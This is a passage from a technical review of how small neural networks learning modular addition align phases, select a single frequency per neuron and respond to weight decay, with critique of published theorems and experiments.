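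In the complex plane, z starts left of the vertical axis, comes closest to zero when it crosses the axis at D = 90 degrees, and then moves away. He and colleagues prove that the path is symmetric about this crossing. So a neuron that starts at 120 degrees takes twice as long to reach 60 degrees as it does to reach 90, and both waves are then back at their starting size. From there it behaves exactly like the neuron in the table.

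If a neuron starts at 120 degrees, its output wave shrinks by 3% and its input wave by 6%, and the neuron reaches 60 degrees after 0.23 time units. If it starts at 170 degrees, the output wave shrinks by 22% and the input wave by 53%. The neuron takes 0.63 time units to reach 90 degrees and another 0.63 to reach 10 degrees.

At exactly 180 degrees, sin D is zero and the phases don't move. If the magnitudes started equal, the input wave shrinks toward zero, the output wave settles at 71% of its starting size, and the neuron stays there. This rest point is unstable, because any deviation from 180 degrees grows. In their web account, He and colleagues compare D to a heavily damped pendulum, which can in principle balance upright but hangs down in practice. Random phases start exactly 180 degrees apart with probability zero, but a neuron that starts close to 180 degrees aligns slowly. Starting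 at 179 degrees, it needs 1.4 time units to reach 90 degrees, and each tenfold reduction in the starting distance from 180 degrees adds about 0.8 time units.

Even a start at exactly 180 degrees prevents alignment only if the input wave is small enough. If α starts at more than 1.41 times β, the first conserved quantity is positive, so the input wave cannot vanish. Instead, the output wave shrinks to zero and then regrows with the aligned phase.

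### What the two theorems prove

He et al. prove two theorems about these dynamics, one about the other frequencies and one about how long alignment takes. Both assume an artificial start in which each neuron has a single randomly chosen frequency, and its input and output waves have the same magnitude κ and independent random phases. Ordinary random weights, by contrast, contain all the frequencies at unequal magnitudes.

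Theorem 5.2 covers the true gradient flow, without the approximation that predictions are uniform. Under that approximation, a frequency that starts at zero stays at zero, because its growth rates are products of its own magnitudes. In the true flow, such a frequency can become nonzero, but by the theorem its magnitudes remain negligible compared with κ as long as no weight in the network exceeds a fixed multiple of κ. The theorem requires a wide network and a κ so small that Mκ³ is close to zero, where M is the number of neurons.

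The proof multiplies a bound on the error by the length of this period, which gives a leak of order Mκ³ relative to κ. For 512 neurons and κ = 0.02, this is about 0.4%, up to a constant factor. To ensure that the period is short, the formal version in the appendix assumes that, with high probability, at least one neuron stays very well aligned throughout. The main text omits this assumption. The well-aligned neuron grows quickly and ends the period within a time of order 1/(pκ). He and colleagues argue for the assumption only briefly, but the assumption is mild, because the best of 512 neurons with random phases typically starts less than half a degree from alignment.

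The formal statement also mistakenly uses the smallest value of the unwanted magnitudes over time, which would guarantee only that they are negligible at some moment. The proof gives the result that matters by bounding them at every moment of the period.

Theorem 5.3 gives the time needed to bring D below a small tolerance δ. Up to constant factors, it is

$$t_\delta\asymp\frac{1}{p\kappa}\Big(1-\Big(\frac{\delta}{\sin D(0)}\Big)^{1/3}+\max\big\{\tfrac{\pi}{2}-|D(0)-\pi|,\,0\big\}\Big)$$

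with D(0) in radians between 0 and 2π. The last term is the extra time for a start on the far side of 90 degrees. The factor 1/(pκ) appears because every rate in the equations is proportional to p and to the size of the waves, so halving κ doubles the time. At time $t_\delta$ the output magnitude is of order κ(sin D(0)/δ)^{1/3}, as the identity for sin D implies. Getting from 90 degrees to 1 degree takes a threefold growth of the output wave, and getting to a tenth of a degree takes a growth of 6.6.

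The theorem allows any starting value, but 180 degrees must be excluded because a neuron that starts there never aligns. As the starting value approaches 180 degrees, the true alignment time grows without limit while the formula stays bounded, so the upper bound in the proof contains a factor 1/sin D(0). The constants are therefore uniform only for starting values at least some fixed distance from 180 degrees.

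A more serious restriction is that Theorem 5.3 covers only the simplified equations. He et al. drop the error terms because they found a system of many neurons too hard to track with the errors included. Theorem 5.2 includes the error terms but does not cover the phases, so neither theorem proves that the true gradient flow aligns a neuron. The proof can probably be extended to a neuron that starts reasonably close to alignment, because reaching a fixed tolerance takes a fixed amount of growth and a time of order 1/(pκ), and over that time the relative error shrinks with Mκ³.

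### Comparison with real training

He and colleagues checked the simplified equations by training their quadratic network, with 512 neurons and κ = 0.02, using stochastic gradient descent. They started each neuron with a single frequency. Heat maps of the first 20 neurons show each neuron's starting frequency getting stronger, and no other frequency is visible even after 5,000 steps.

He and colleagues also plotted the phases and magnitudes of one neuron during this training run and compared them with a solution of the simplified equations from the same start. The curves agree well by eye, but they report no numerical measure of the difference. In the training run, 2φ and ψ approach each other while both magnitudes stay nearly flat, and around step 4,000 the magnitudes begin to rise steeply. The equations predict this order because the magnitudes need to grow only two- or threefold for the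 phases to align, which looks small next to their later growth. A second solution, for a start between 90 and 180 degrees, has the predicted slight dip in the magnitudes before they rise.

This comparison supports dropping the error terms, at least for the plotted neuron. It does not test the artificial start, because the training run and the simplified equations both use it.

### How much alignment fits into the early phase

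Alignment can finish while the weights are tiny because the network's scores start far below the level at which they matter. With quadratic activation, a neuron contributes to the scores in proportion to α²β. Doubling both α and β multiplies this contribution by eight and, by the identity for sin D, reduces the misalignment by about the same factor. If all 512 neurons were aligned at κ = 0.02, with their phases and frequencies evenly spread, the correct answer's score would be about 0.002. The scores could then grow 500-fold before reaching 1, while the misalignment fell by a similar factor.

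Suppose every neuron started 60 degrees from alignment and was 3.5 degrees from it by the time its output wave had doubled. The network would then give the correct answer a probability of about 4.5%, compared with 4.3% for a uniform guess. The average loss would have fallen only from 3.14 to 3.11, even though each neuron's phases were almost aligned.

In a real network, neurons start with different misalignments, and the best-aligned ones grow first. The next table shows the state of five neurons when a perfectly aligned one has grown tenfold, again computed by numerically integrating the simplified equations.

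| Starting misalignment | 0° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output wave, R | 10 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Misalignment now | 0° | 0.2° | 1.3° | 7° | about 100° |

With 512 neurons and κ = 0.02, the correct answers' scores are by then approaching 1, so the early phase is ending for the whole network. Neurons that started within 90 degrees, on average half of them, are nearly aligned. A neuron that started at 170 degrees has barely reached the halfway point, and the equations no longer describe what happens to it.

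A smaller κ does not remove this problem, because it lengthens the early phase in proportion to 1/κ but slows every neuron by the same factor. However small κ is, the neurons that start almost aligned leave the early phase after about 0.62 time units, when the neuron that started at 170 degrees is still near 90 degrees. The convergence in Theorem 5.3 from almost any starting phase therefore holds for the simplified equations, but in a real network the early phase ends before some neurons have aligned.

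He and colleagues write that the initial stage is sufficient for understanding how the features emerge. This is a fair claim about phase alignment in neurons with a favourable start, but it is too strong for the remaining neurons and for everything that happens as the probability rises from 4.5% to nearly 100%. He and colleagues trace the instability of quadratic networks to the head start of the well-aligned neurons. As a remedy, they suggest normalised gradient descent, which limits how much gradient size affects the speed of training. In their ReLU network trained with AdamW, all 512 neurons ended up aligned, so those with a poor start must have caught up through some process that these equations leave out.

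## How one frequency wins within a neuron

The alignment theorems assume that each neuron starts with a single frequency, but ordinary random weights contain all of them. The frequencies grow independently in the early phase, yet each trained neuron ends up with just one. This happens because the waves grow faster than exponentially, which turns a small lead into a large one.

### Small leads and blow-up times

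Under exponential growth, dx/dt = x, a quantity that starts 10% ahead of another stays exactly 10% ahead. Under dx/dt = x², the relative growth rate is x itself, so the larger quantity pulls away. A start at x₀ gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t). For starts at 0.010 and 0.011, the values are:

| Time | 0 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Start at 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.092 | 1.100 |
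| Ratio | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 11 |

The larger quantity reaches infinity at time 90.9, when the smaller one is still only 0.11.

A neuron's modes follow nearly the same equation. In a neuron with separate input vectors, an aligned mode whose three Fourier coefficients start at equal size follows that equation exactly, apart from a constant factor. With a shared input vector, the growth of an aligned output wave approaches dβ/dt = 2pβ² as the wave gets larger.

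A mode's blow-up time is when its magnitudes reach infinity under the simplified equations. According to Wang and colleagues, the mode with the earliest blow-up time dominates the neuron. As that time approaches, its magnitudes grow without bound while those of every other mode stay finite. This holds for any starting magnitudes and phases, as long as no magnitude passes through zero on the way. The dominant mode's phases align as it blows up. Weight decay can stop a slow mode from blowing up, but without decay, which mode dominates depends only on the order of the blow-up times.

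The blow-up time depends only on the mode's own starting weights. In the equations for separate input vectors, the squared sizes of $\hat u_k$, $\hat v_k$ and $\hat w_k$ all grow at the same rate. Let A, A′ and B be their starting values, and let q be the amount by which each has grown. If the misalignment D starts below 90 degrees, integrating the growth rate of q gives

$$T=\int_0^\infty\frac{dq}{2C\sqrt{(A+q)(A'+q)(B+q)-AA'B\sin^2 D}}$$

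where C is the constant from the mode equations. A start above 90 degrees adds the time during which the waves first shrink and then recover. If all three coefficients start twice as large, the blow-up time halves.

A shared input vector leads to a similar integral. The next table gives its value, in units of 1/(pκ), for a mode whose input and output waves both start at magnitude κ. The bottom row shows how much larger both starting magnitudes would have to be for the mode to tie with a perfectly aligned one.

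| Starting misalignment | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 170° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blow-up time | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Extra magnitude needed to tie | 0% | 2% | 8% | 21% | 44% | 200% |

### When all magnitudes start equal

He and colleagues call this competition a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. Their Corollary 6.1 covers a quadratic neuron whose shared input vector contains every frequency. It assumes that all input and output magnitudes equal κ and that all phases are independent and random. Under the simplified equations, the frequency whose misalignment starts closest to zero wins.

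The corollary also bounds the time $t_\varepsilon$ at which every other output magnitude is at most a fraction ε of the winner's. With probability at least 1 − p^(−c), up to logarithmic factors, and up to a constant factor in the time,

$$t_\varepsilon\lesssim\frac{\pi^2}{\kappa\,p^{2c+3}}+\frac{(c+1)\log p+\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}}{p\kappa\,\big(1-2c^2\pi^2(\log p/p)^2\big)}$$

The constant c controls the trade-off between the probability that the bound holds and the time it allows. For large p the left-hand fraction is negligible, so the bound is of order log p/(pκ). The probability is below one mainly because two frequencies may start almost equally well aligned, and then neither dominates quickly.

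The proof that the ranking never changes uses a comparison lemma for ordinary differential equations. When all magnitudes start equal, α² − 2β² has the same value at every frequency, so the output magnitude and the misalignment follow the same pair of equations at every frequency. In these equations, a larger misalignment slows the growth of the output wave, and a smaller output wave slows alignment. The lemma applies to such systems and implies that if two frequencies start with the same magnitude, the one with the smaller initial misalignment keeps the smaller misalignment and has the larger output wave from then on.

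He and colleagues then follow the ratio of the winner's output wave to the runner-up's in size. The difference in alignment lifts this ratio slightly above 1 during a very short initial period, which accounts for the small left-hand fraction in the bound. After that, the ratio rises mainly because the larger wave grows faster.

The factor log p in the bound is unnecessary. If the winning frequency starts within 90 degrees of alignment, it blows up by time 0.75/(pκ), and its lead over the others has passed every threshold by then. The corollary also has a sign error in the term containing ε, which should be log(1 − ε), as in the proof, instead of log(1/(1 − ε)). The printed bound is still true, but it wrongly suggests that a stricter threshold takes less time to reach.

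A more serious problem is that the winner must grow a lot before it is clearly ahead. For p = 23, the two smallest of the 11 misalignments are on average 15 and 30 degrees, and their blow-up times differ by only 1.5%. According to the simplified equations, when the winner's output wave has grown tenfold, the runner-up's has grown 8.4-fold. With 512 neurons and κ = 0.02, the early phase ends at about this point, so the equations stop applying while the two waves are still nearly the same size.

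To become ten times as large as the runner-up, the winner would have to grow nearly 500-fold, which could happen in the early phase only if κ were about 50 times smaller. For p = 113, the two best of the 56 misalignments are even closer together, so the winner would have to grow about 11,000-fold. The corollary is correct for the simplified equations, but it describes training only when the starting weights are extremely small.

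### When the magnitudes differ

The corollary covers only frequencies of equal magnitude, a special case that is probably unhelpful. In Gaussian random weights, the standard deviation of a frequency's magnitude is about half its mean. Being perfectly aligned instead of 90 degrees off helps a frequency only as much as a 21% larger magnitude would, so among frequencies that start within 90 degrees, magnitude will often matter more than alignment.

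In their informal account, He and colleagues do let the magnitudes vary, and they write that the frequency with the largest starting magnitudes and the smallest misalignment wins. This rule doesn't cover every case, because the frequency with the largest magnitudes is often not the best aligned, and the one with the largest input magnitude may not have the largest output magnitude. Blow-up time can be used to compare frequencies in these cases because it combines both magnitudes and the misalignment into one number.

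Unequal magnitudes also make the competition faster. Suppose two aligned frequencies start with one 20% larger than the other in both waves. When the larger one has grown tenfold, it is 3.4 times the size of the smaller. The neuron is still far from a pure wave, but this lead is much larger than the one a frequency misaligned by 15 degrees gains over one misaligned by 30 degrees.

Simulations by He and colleagues cover this general case. They trained a quadratic network from small, fully random weights and plotted every frequency of one neuron. The frequency that won started with a comparatively large magnitude and a small misalignment, and its growth accelerated while the others grew slowly. They also computed the output magnitude after 10,000 steps for a range of starting magnitudes and misalignments. It was higher for larger starting magnitudes and smaller misalignments, as the equations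 predict.

These plots illustrate the mechanism, but He and colleagues do not report how often the predicted frequency wins across a network. The small test by Wang and colleagues with p = 7 comes closest to such a count.

In their work on groups, He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest starting magnitude wins and that its lead grows exponentially. Their result holds when all phases start aligned and the weight vectors keep a fixed length. Each frequency must also have the same magnitude in the input and output vectors, though different frequencies may have different magnitudes.

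The time this takes depends on the logarithm of the starting lead. If the leading frequency starts 10% ahead of the runner-up, the bound on the time it takes to become ten times as large as the runner-up contains the factor log(9/0.1) = 4.5. With a 1% lead, the factor is log(9/0.01) = 6.8, so the bound is about 50% longer for a lead one tenth the size.

He and colleagues prove one theorem for the case where only the phases vary and another for the case where only the magnitudes vary. In each case, the winning frequency can be predicted in advance, but random weights vary in both phase and magnitude.

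### Convergence from random weights on a sphere

Theorem 4.3, the main theorem in the work on groups, shows that every neuron converges to a single aligned frequency with probability one. It applies to neurons that start in ordinary random directions, with unequal magnitudes and unaligned phases at all frequencies. Unlike the results for the two special cases, it does not determine which frequency wins or how long convergence takes.

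He et al. prove this for quadratic neurons with separate input vectors, trained on the full table under the simplified loss, with the scores multiplied by a small fixed factor a. They use projected gradient flow, which removes the part of the gradient that points along each weight vector. Each neuron's weight vectors u, v and w can therefore turn but keep length 1, so each moves on a unit sphere.

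Let α, α′ and β be the magnitudes of u, v and w at frequency k, scaled so that a pure wave of length 1 has magnitude 1. Up to a constant factor, the energy function is

$$\Omega=\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\alpha_k\,\alpha'_k\,\beta_k\cos D_k$$

This is the same energy that appears in the early phase without the length constraint, adapted to separate input vectors. With Fourier coefficients on the same scale, and a suitable unit of time s, the projected flow is

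$$\frac{d\hat u_k}{ds}=\hat w_k\,\overline{\hat v_k}-\Omega\,\hat u_k$$

for every k other than 0, and v and w have matching equations. The last term comes from the projection. It acts on all frequencies and all three vectors at the same relative rate Ω, so it does not favour any of them. The other term makes strong, well-aligned frequencies grow. Since the total length cannot change, they grow at the expense of the rest.

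The energy rises along the flow, and its largest possible value is 1. A neuron reaches this value only if all three vectors lie at one shared frequency with D = 0. Every frequency has the same maximum, so the maximum does not determine which frequency a neuron learns.

### Why the flow does not stop at a mixture

Rising energy does not guarantee that the neuron reaches the maximum, because the flow could come to rest at a lower value. The energy is a polynomial in the weights, so gradient flow on the sphere always converges to a single rest point. He et al. therefore classify all the rest points and exclude those without a single aligned frequency.

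An aligned neuron that divides its squared magnitude equally between two frequencies is at rest, because neither frequency has an advantage. Its energy is 2 × 0.5^(3/2) = 0.71. Shifting to a 60–40 split raises the energy to 0.72, and shifting entirely to one frequency raises it to 1. The equal split is therefore a saddle point, from which the energy rises in at least one direction. The proof shows that every positive-energy mixture of frequencies has such a direction.

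A neuron can also be stationary at zero energy, for example with u at frequency 1, v at frequency 2 and w at frequency 3. The three vectors have no frequency in common, so every product in the equations is zero. But adding a small frequency-1 wave of size δ to both v and w, with aligned phases, raises the energy by about δ², so the stationary point is a saddle point too.

Random starting weights almost never lead to a saddle point of this kind, because the starts that do form a set of zero volume. Similarly, a ball rolls along a ridge without falling to either side only if it starts on an exact line. Near each saddle point, the positions from which the flow never leaves the neighbourhood lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Tracing the flow backwards from such a surface gives another set of zero volume, and countably many of these sets cover all the starts that end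 at saddle points. For this proof, He and colleagues adapted an argument from earlier work on ordinary gradient descent.

Rest points with negative energy need a different argument, based on the difference between the squared magnitudes of u and v at one frequency. This difference would stay constant without the projection, and the projection multiplies it by exp(−2∫Ω ds). With random initial weights the difference does not start at exactly zero, so it would grow without limit if the energy approached a negative value. That is impossible because the weights stay on a sphere.

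The same factor rules out training that ends at the rest point where only the averages of the weights remain. The energy is zero at that point and never falls during training, so a run that ended there would have zero or negative energy throughout. The differences could then never shrink, but they would have to vanish for the run to reach that point.

### Groups in which the order matters

For operations such as the composition of permutations, a Fourier coefficient can be a d × d matrix instead of a number. He and colleagues prove that each neuron still keeps one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate), and that its three coefficient matrices become rank one, each a single column times a single row. Phase alignment becomes three conditions, in which each matrix is a positive multiple of a product of the other two in a particular order, with a conjugate transpose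 in two of the three cases. With ordinary numbers the order does not matter, and one phase condition implies all three. The choice of representation is also more informative here because the energy maxima have different heights. Larger matrices have lower maxima, yet when He and colleagues trained networks on the 24 permutations of four objects, neurons ended up with larger matrices more often. They attribute this to the starting weights, in which the squared magnitude of a representation is on average proportional to d. This initial advantage apparently matters more than the height of the final maximum, although He and colleagues have not proved a theorem about these proportions.

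### When the weights are free to grow

In ordinary training, the lengths of weight vectors change. He and colleagues handle growth in a separate second stage, in which they freeze the directions and train only the factor a, shared by all neurons. If the directions give the correct answer the highest score for every pair, and the network is wide enough, then a grows at least logarithmically with time, and the loss falls below any level ε in a time proportional to 1/ε. Their experiments produced single-frequency neurons for a task equivalent to addition modulo 15. Because the experiments follow the same two stages, they do not test whether training on the sphere resembles ordinary training.

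Fixing the length changes little for a single neuron. Suppose u, v and w start with the same length N and follow the simplified equations without any constraint. Their squared lengths grow at the same rate, so the lengths stay equal. Substituting N times a unit vector for each shows that the directions follow the same path as on the sphere, but N times as fast. N goes to infinity at the blow-up time, so the directions reach their limit in finite time, whereas on the sphere they only approach it as time goes to infinity. The convergence theorem therefore also holds for the directions of an unconstrained neuron with equal starting lengths, as long as the predictions are uniform.

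However, the predictions do not stay uniform. Towards the end of the competition, the losing waves hardly change in size while the winner grows, so their relative size falls roughly in inverse proportion to the winner's size. A neuron that grows tenfold before the early phase ends still has clearly visible remnants of other frequencies. Smaller starting weights allow more growth before then, which solves the problem for the fastest neuron in a network.

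As with phase alignment, the fastest neuron ends the early phase before the competition between frequencies has finished in the slower neurons, whatever the value of κ. For example, if an aligned mode's blow-up time is 1.5 times that of the fastest neuron in the network, the mode has grown only about 2.5-fold when the fastest neuron blows up. By then, an initial 20% lead over another aligned mode in the same neuron has increased to only about 60%.

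On the sphere, no neuron can outgrow the others, so slow neurons have as much time as they need. This is the constraint's biggest difference from ordinary gradient descent. The constraint is also useful in practice, and He and colleagues suggest gradient descent on a sphere as another way to stabilise quadratic networks. AdamW also evens out the speeds, but it adjusts each weight separately, which generally mixes the frequencies and makes the equations used in the proofs invalid.

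The sphere also makes the true loss easier to analyze. Under the simplified loss, a neuron gets within any chosen distance of a single frequency after a time proportional to 1/a. He and colleagues bound the squared distance between the simplified and true flows over that time by a constant times a. For a small enough a, the true flow on the sphere therefore also comes as close as desired to a single aligned frequency, although the bound does not guarantee that it stays there. No comparable bound covers a full network whose weights are free to grow.

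## Weight decay as a threshold for growth

Many experiments on modular addition use weight decay, but the theorems of He and colleagues on alignment and competition leave it out. It is easy to add to the analysis of the early phase. Decay shrinks a mode at a rate proportional to its size, while growth is proportional to the square of its size, so only sufficiently large modes can grow.

### A clock that stops

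Take the mode equations for separate input vectors, the first of which is $d\hat u_k/dt= C\,\hat w_k\overline{\hat v_k}-\lambda\hat u_k$. Write each coefficient as a shrinking factor times a new variable that runs on a different clock s:

$$\hat u_k(t)=e^{-\lambda t}X(s),\quad \hat v_k(t)=e^{-\lambda t}Y(s),\quad \hat w_k(t)=e^{-\lambda t}Z(s),\qquad s=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

By the product rule, the left side becomes $-\lambda\hat u_k+e^{-\lambda t}\,X'(s)\,ds/dt$, which equals $-\lambda\hat u_k+e^{-2\lambda t}X'(s)$ because $ds/dt=e^{-\lambda t}$. The decay terms on the two sides cancel. The growth term is a product of two coefficients, so it also carries the factor $e^{-2\lambda t}$. Dividing by this factor gives $dX/ds=C\,Z\,\overline{Y}$, the equation without decay.

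However, s only rises to 1/λ as t goes to infinity. Let T be the mode's blow-up time without decay. If T is below 1/λ, s reaches T and the mode blows up, at the later true time −log(1 − λT)/λ. If T is above 1/λ, s never reaches T, so X, Y and Z approach finite values and the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ takes the mode to zero. If T = 1/λ, the mode approaches a size at which growth and decay balance.

The same substitution works for a quadratic neuron with a shared input vector. The averages of the weight vectors have no growth term, so they always shrink to zero.

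Wang and colleagues use this change of variables to prove their Proposition 2, but they state the survival condition as s* < C/λ. This is equivalent to T < 1/λ, because they multiply time by C to remove C from the equations, which makes the blow-up time s* = CT. The proposition does not mention this rescaling, so a reader could take s* to be the blow-up time of the mode equations with λ = 0 and get a condition that is wrong by a factor of C. For GELU and p = 113, C is below 0.01 in all the usual scalings of the Fourier coefficients, so the condition would be more than a hundred times too strict.

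### Two starts on either side of the threshold

Adding weight decay to the earlier example gives dx/dt = x² − λx. With λ = 0.0105, the rescaled time approaches 1/λ ≈ 95.2 but never reaches it. Without decay, x blows up at time 100 if it starts at 0.010 and at time 90.9 if it starts at 0.011, so with decay the first should shrink toward zero and the second should grow. This also follows directly from the equation, because for positive x, x² − λx is positive only when x is above 0.0105.

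| Time | 0 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 280 | 290 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0092 | 0.0075 | 0.0062 | 0.0054 | 0.0051 |
| Start at 0.011 | 0.0110 | 0.0121 | 0.0167 | 0.0282 | 0.0749 | 0.233 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 14 | 46 |

The larger quantity reaches infinity at time 294, and by time 500 the smaller one has fallen to 0.001.

Decay preserves the order of the blow-up times, so it doesn't change which frequency comes to dominate a neuron, but it does widen that frequency's lead. When the larger quantity reaches 0.092, it is 17 times the smaller one with decay and 1.8 times without. In this equation, decay multiplies the larger quantity's percentage lead at a given size by a factor that approaches 1/(1 − λT) near its blow-up, where T is its blow-up time without decay. The factor is 2 if T is half of 1/λ and 10 if T is nine tenths of it. Decay can therefore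 separate two nearly tied frequencies before the early phase ends, but only when the leading one starts barely large enough to grow despite decay.

The phases also evolve on the new clock. Decay shrinks all the coefficients of a mode at the same relative rate, so it does not change their phases, and alignment stops when the clock stops. For example, the shared-input neuron that starts 60 degrees from alignment is within 3.5 degrees of it at time 0.41/(pκ), well before its blow-up. If 1/λ equals that time, the wave vanishes even though its phases are almost aligned.

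### Small starts under fixed decay

Blow-up times are proportional to 1/κ, so the largest weight decay at which a mode can still grow is proportional to κ. For a shared-input mode whose two waves both start at κ, the limit is about 1.6pκ if the phases start aligned and 0.5pκ if they start 170 degrees apart. With p = 23 and κ = 0.02, the aligned mode grows for any weight decay λ below 0.74 when the loss is summed over all 529 pairs. Averaging the loss instead divides the gradient by 529 and lowers the limit to 0.0014.

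At any fixed λ above zero, weights that start small enough shrink to zero. This restricts the small-initialisation theorems of He and colleagues. Theorem 5.2 requires Mκ³ to be close to zero, and the simplified flow in Theorem 5.3 is the limit as κ goes to zero. Neither theorem conflicts with the shrinkage, because both set λ = 0. A version with decay would have to let λ shrink at least as fast as κ. If λ is a fixed multiple of pκ below the threshold, the change of time variable extends the results for the simplified equations to this case. The convergence theorem on the sphere is unaffected, because decay acts along each weight vector and the projection removes it.

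This restriction was deduced from the mode equations. The nearest published result is in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* by Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), who studied networks with no activation function and a single output. They proved that with weight decay and at least two hidden layers, zero weights are a local minimum of the loss whatever the data. With one hidden layer, zero is a saddle point if the signal in the data is stronger than the decay, and the global minimum otherwise. The modular addition network has one hidden layer, but a quadratic neuron multiplies three weights together when it contributes to a score, as a linear network with two hidden layers does. In both cases the gradient near zero is too weak to overcome decay. Ziyin and colleagues also argue that standard starting weights can lie in the region from which training shrinks them to zero, and their simulated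 tanh and ReLU networks with two hidden layers got stuck there when the signal was weak.

Wang and colleagues discuss small starting weights and weight decay in an appendix, but they describe decay as what stops weights from growing too large. In their mode equations, decay is also stronger than growth when weights are near zero.

A collapse can also happen late in training. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) used AdamW to train quadratic networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels randomised. At a weight decay of 20, a network reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, but then its weights shrank towards zero and its accuracy fell to chance. They saw this only with activations whose power series starts at degree two or higher. This fits the threshold argument, because once such a network's weights are small enough, the gradient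 cannot make them grow again. They also saw the collapse only with adaptive optimisers such as AdamW. But *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports runs with plain gradient descent, on addition modulo 23, in which training accuracy rose above 90% and later fell back below it.

A ReLU neuron has no such threshold on its starting size. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the growth equations for two-layer ReLU networks in regression. If a neuron's input and output weights are equally large, its size changes at a relative rate of 2q − λ, where q measures how well the neuron's direction matches the remaining error. This rate doesn't depend on the neuron's size, so even a very small neuron grows if q exceeds λ/2. Smaller starting weights only keep the network near zero for longer.

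### Four levels of decay

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of decay on their GELU network with 2,000 neurons and p = 113, again with 80% of the table and 10% random labels. The outcome depended strongly on λ:

| λ | Correctly labelled pairs | Randomly labelled pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | almost all learned | almost all learned | almost 100% accuracy |
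| 0.0005 | learned | not retained | high accuracy |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

They report that all the weights shrink to zero when decay is too strong. They also plotted each neuron's norm (the overall size of its weights) against its sparsity (the share of its squared Fourier magnitude at its strongest frequency). Between epochs 10 and 2,000, the norms of most neurons shrank towards zero while a few grew, and all the growing neurons had fairly high sparsity. They give values for norm and sparsity only in the plots.

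The growth was concentrated in the sparsest neurons and coincided with the rise in accuracy. The change in a neuron's squared norm has two parts, a contribution from the training loss and a reduction from weight decay. In the sparsest neurons, nearly all of the training loss's contribution came from correctly labelled pairs.

The survivors should be sparse because of the threshold. In the full-table equations with λ = 0.0001, a neuron of typical starting length could just about maintain that length against weight decay if all its weights lay on one aligned wave. Random weights spread the same length over 56 frequencies, which leaves a typical mode at about an eighth of the threshold size.

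### Where the threshold is in the wrong place

The same calculation overestimates how many modes die out. Starting weights in this network were about 0.022, so without decay a typical aligned mode would need roughly 76,000 time units to blow up, and even the fastest of the network's 112,000 modes would need more than 30,000. Setting λ = 0.0001 limits the available time to 10,000 units, so no mode should survive, yet the network learned at this decay and at one five times as strong.

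The missing pairs and random labels probably account for the difference. With GELU, they add a gradient term that is proportional to the weights, as decay is, so the starting size of the weights does not affect which is larger. A rough calculation for this set-up, which treats the imbalances in the training set as random, gives a threshold of about λ = 0.0007. Zero weights are unstable below this threshold and a local minimum above it. The threshold lies between 0.0005, where the network learned, and 0.001, where it collapsed. Presumably the extra term enlarges some neurons until the full-table signal dominates and determines their frequencies.

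Wang and colleagues also found that, with a suitable decay, smaller starting weights could shorten training. If there were a threshold on starting size, smaller weights should have prevented learning. So Proposition 2, though sound for the full-table equations, does not explain where their own network stops learning.

The optimiser also complicates the comparison. The main runs apparently used Adam with the decay penalty inside the loss. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* that such a penalty is equivalent to weight decay for gradient descent but not for Adam. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, whereas AdamW applies decay separately. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,000 times as much decay with AdamW to get similar results.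 The choice of optimiser changes the path to a local minimum of the penalised loss but not the minimum's location.

The small test with p = 7 avoids both complications, since it used gradient descent on the full table. Only about half of its neurons developed a dominant frequency, but weight decay cannot be the reason. With λ = 0.0001 and starting weights of about 0.14, a typical aligned mode blows up after about 185 time units, and the run lasts 10,000. More likely, the faster neurons ended the early phase before the others had developed a dominant frequency.

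### Memorised labels and the lower limit

The early-phase analysis doesn't cover the other rows of the sweep, because fitting individual labels requires predictions that differ from pair to pair. With λ = 0, there is no weight decay to stop growth, so every mode can grow. The mode equations therefore don't explain the 0% accuracy on held-out pairs.

Fourier features may have been present despite that score. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks trained on modular arithmetic with many wrong labels can contain a structure that generalises, but fitting those labels suppresses its effect on the output. With 80% of the labels wrong, they used the structure's frequencies to extract it and got almost perfect test accuracy.

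Weight decay is not always necessary for generalisation. The quadratic networks of Doshi and colleagues reached nearly 100% accuracy on held-out pairs without it, while also fitting the 35% of training labels that were random. They had two groups of neurons, one with concentrated frequencies and one without. Removing the least concentrated neurons first lowered accuracy on the random labels but left held-out accuracy high. Removing the most concentrated neurons first had the opposite effect.

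With a decay of 15, the unconcentrated group almost disappeared and the network stopped fitting the wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues describe this as decay converting memorising neurons into generalising ones, but in the GELU network most neurons shrank instead. In both cases, decay removed the neurons that served only a few examples. The mode equations cannot predict how strong decay must be for this to happen, because that depends on the errors left after the network has fitted most of the data. At that stage, decay also keeps the hidden layer's gradient from vanishing and can keep changing the features after memorisation.

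Such sweeps often show a lower limit on weight decay as well. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates, from 210 runs on modular addition, that transformers need a decay of about 0.016 to grok within the training time allowed. Below that they memorise, and at much higher values they collapse. A survival threshold can explain only the collapse, because it sets a maximum decay but no minimum.

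Not every failure to learn comes from weight decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* maps 7,560 runs over learning rate and decay. One run, with a learning rate of 2.4 and a decay of 0.00012, grokked. Another, with a learning rate of 29 and a decay of 0.00019, never fitted the training data. Under gradient flow the learning rate only changes the speed of training, so the second run probably failed because of its step size.

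## What the hidden layer learns once the output layer has fitted the data

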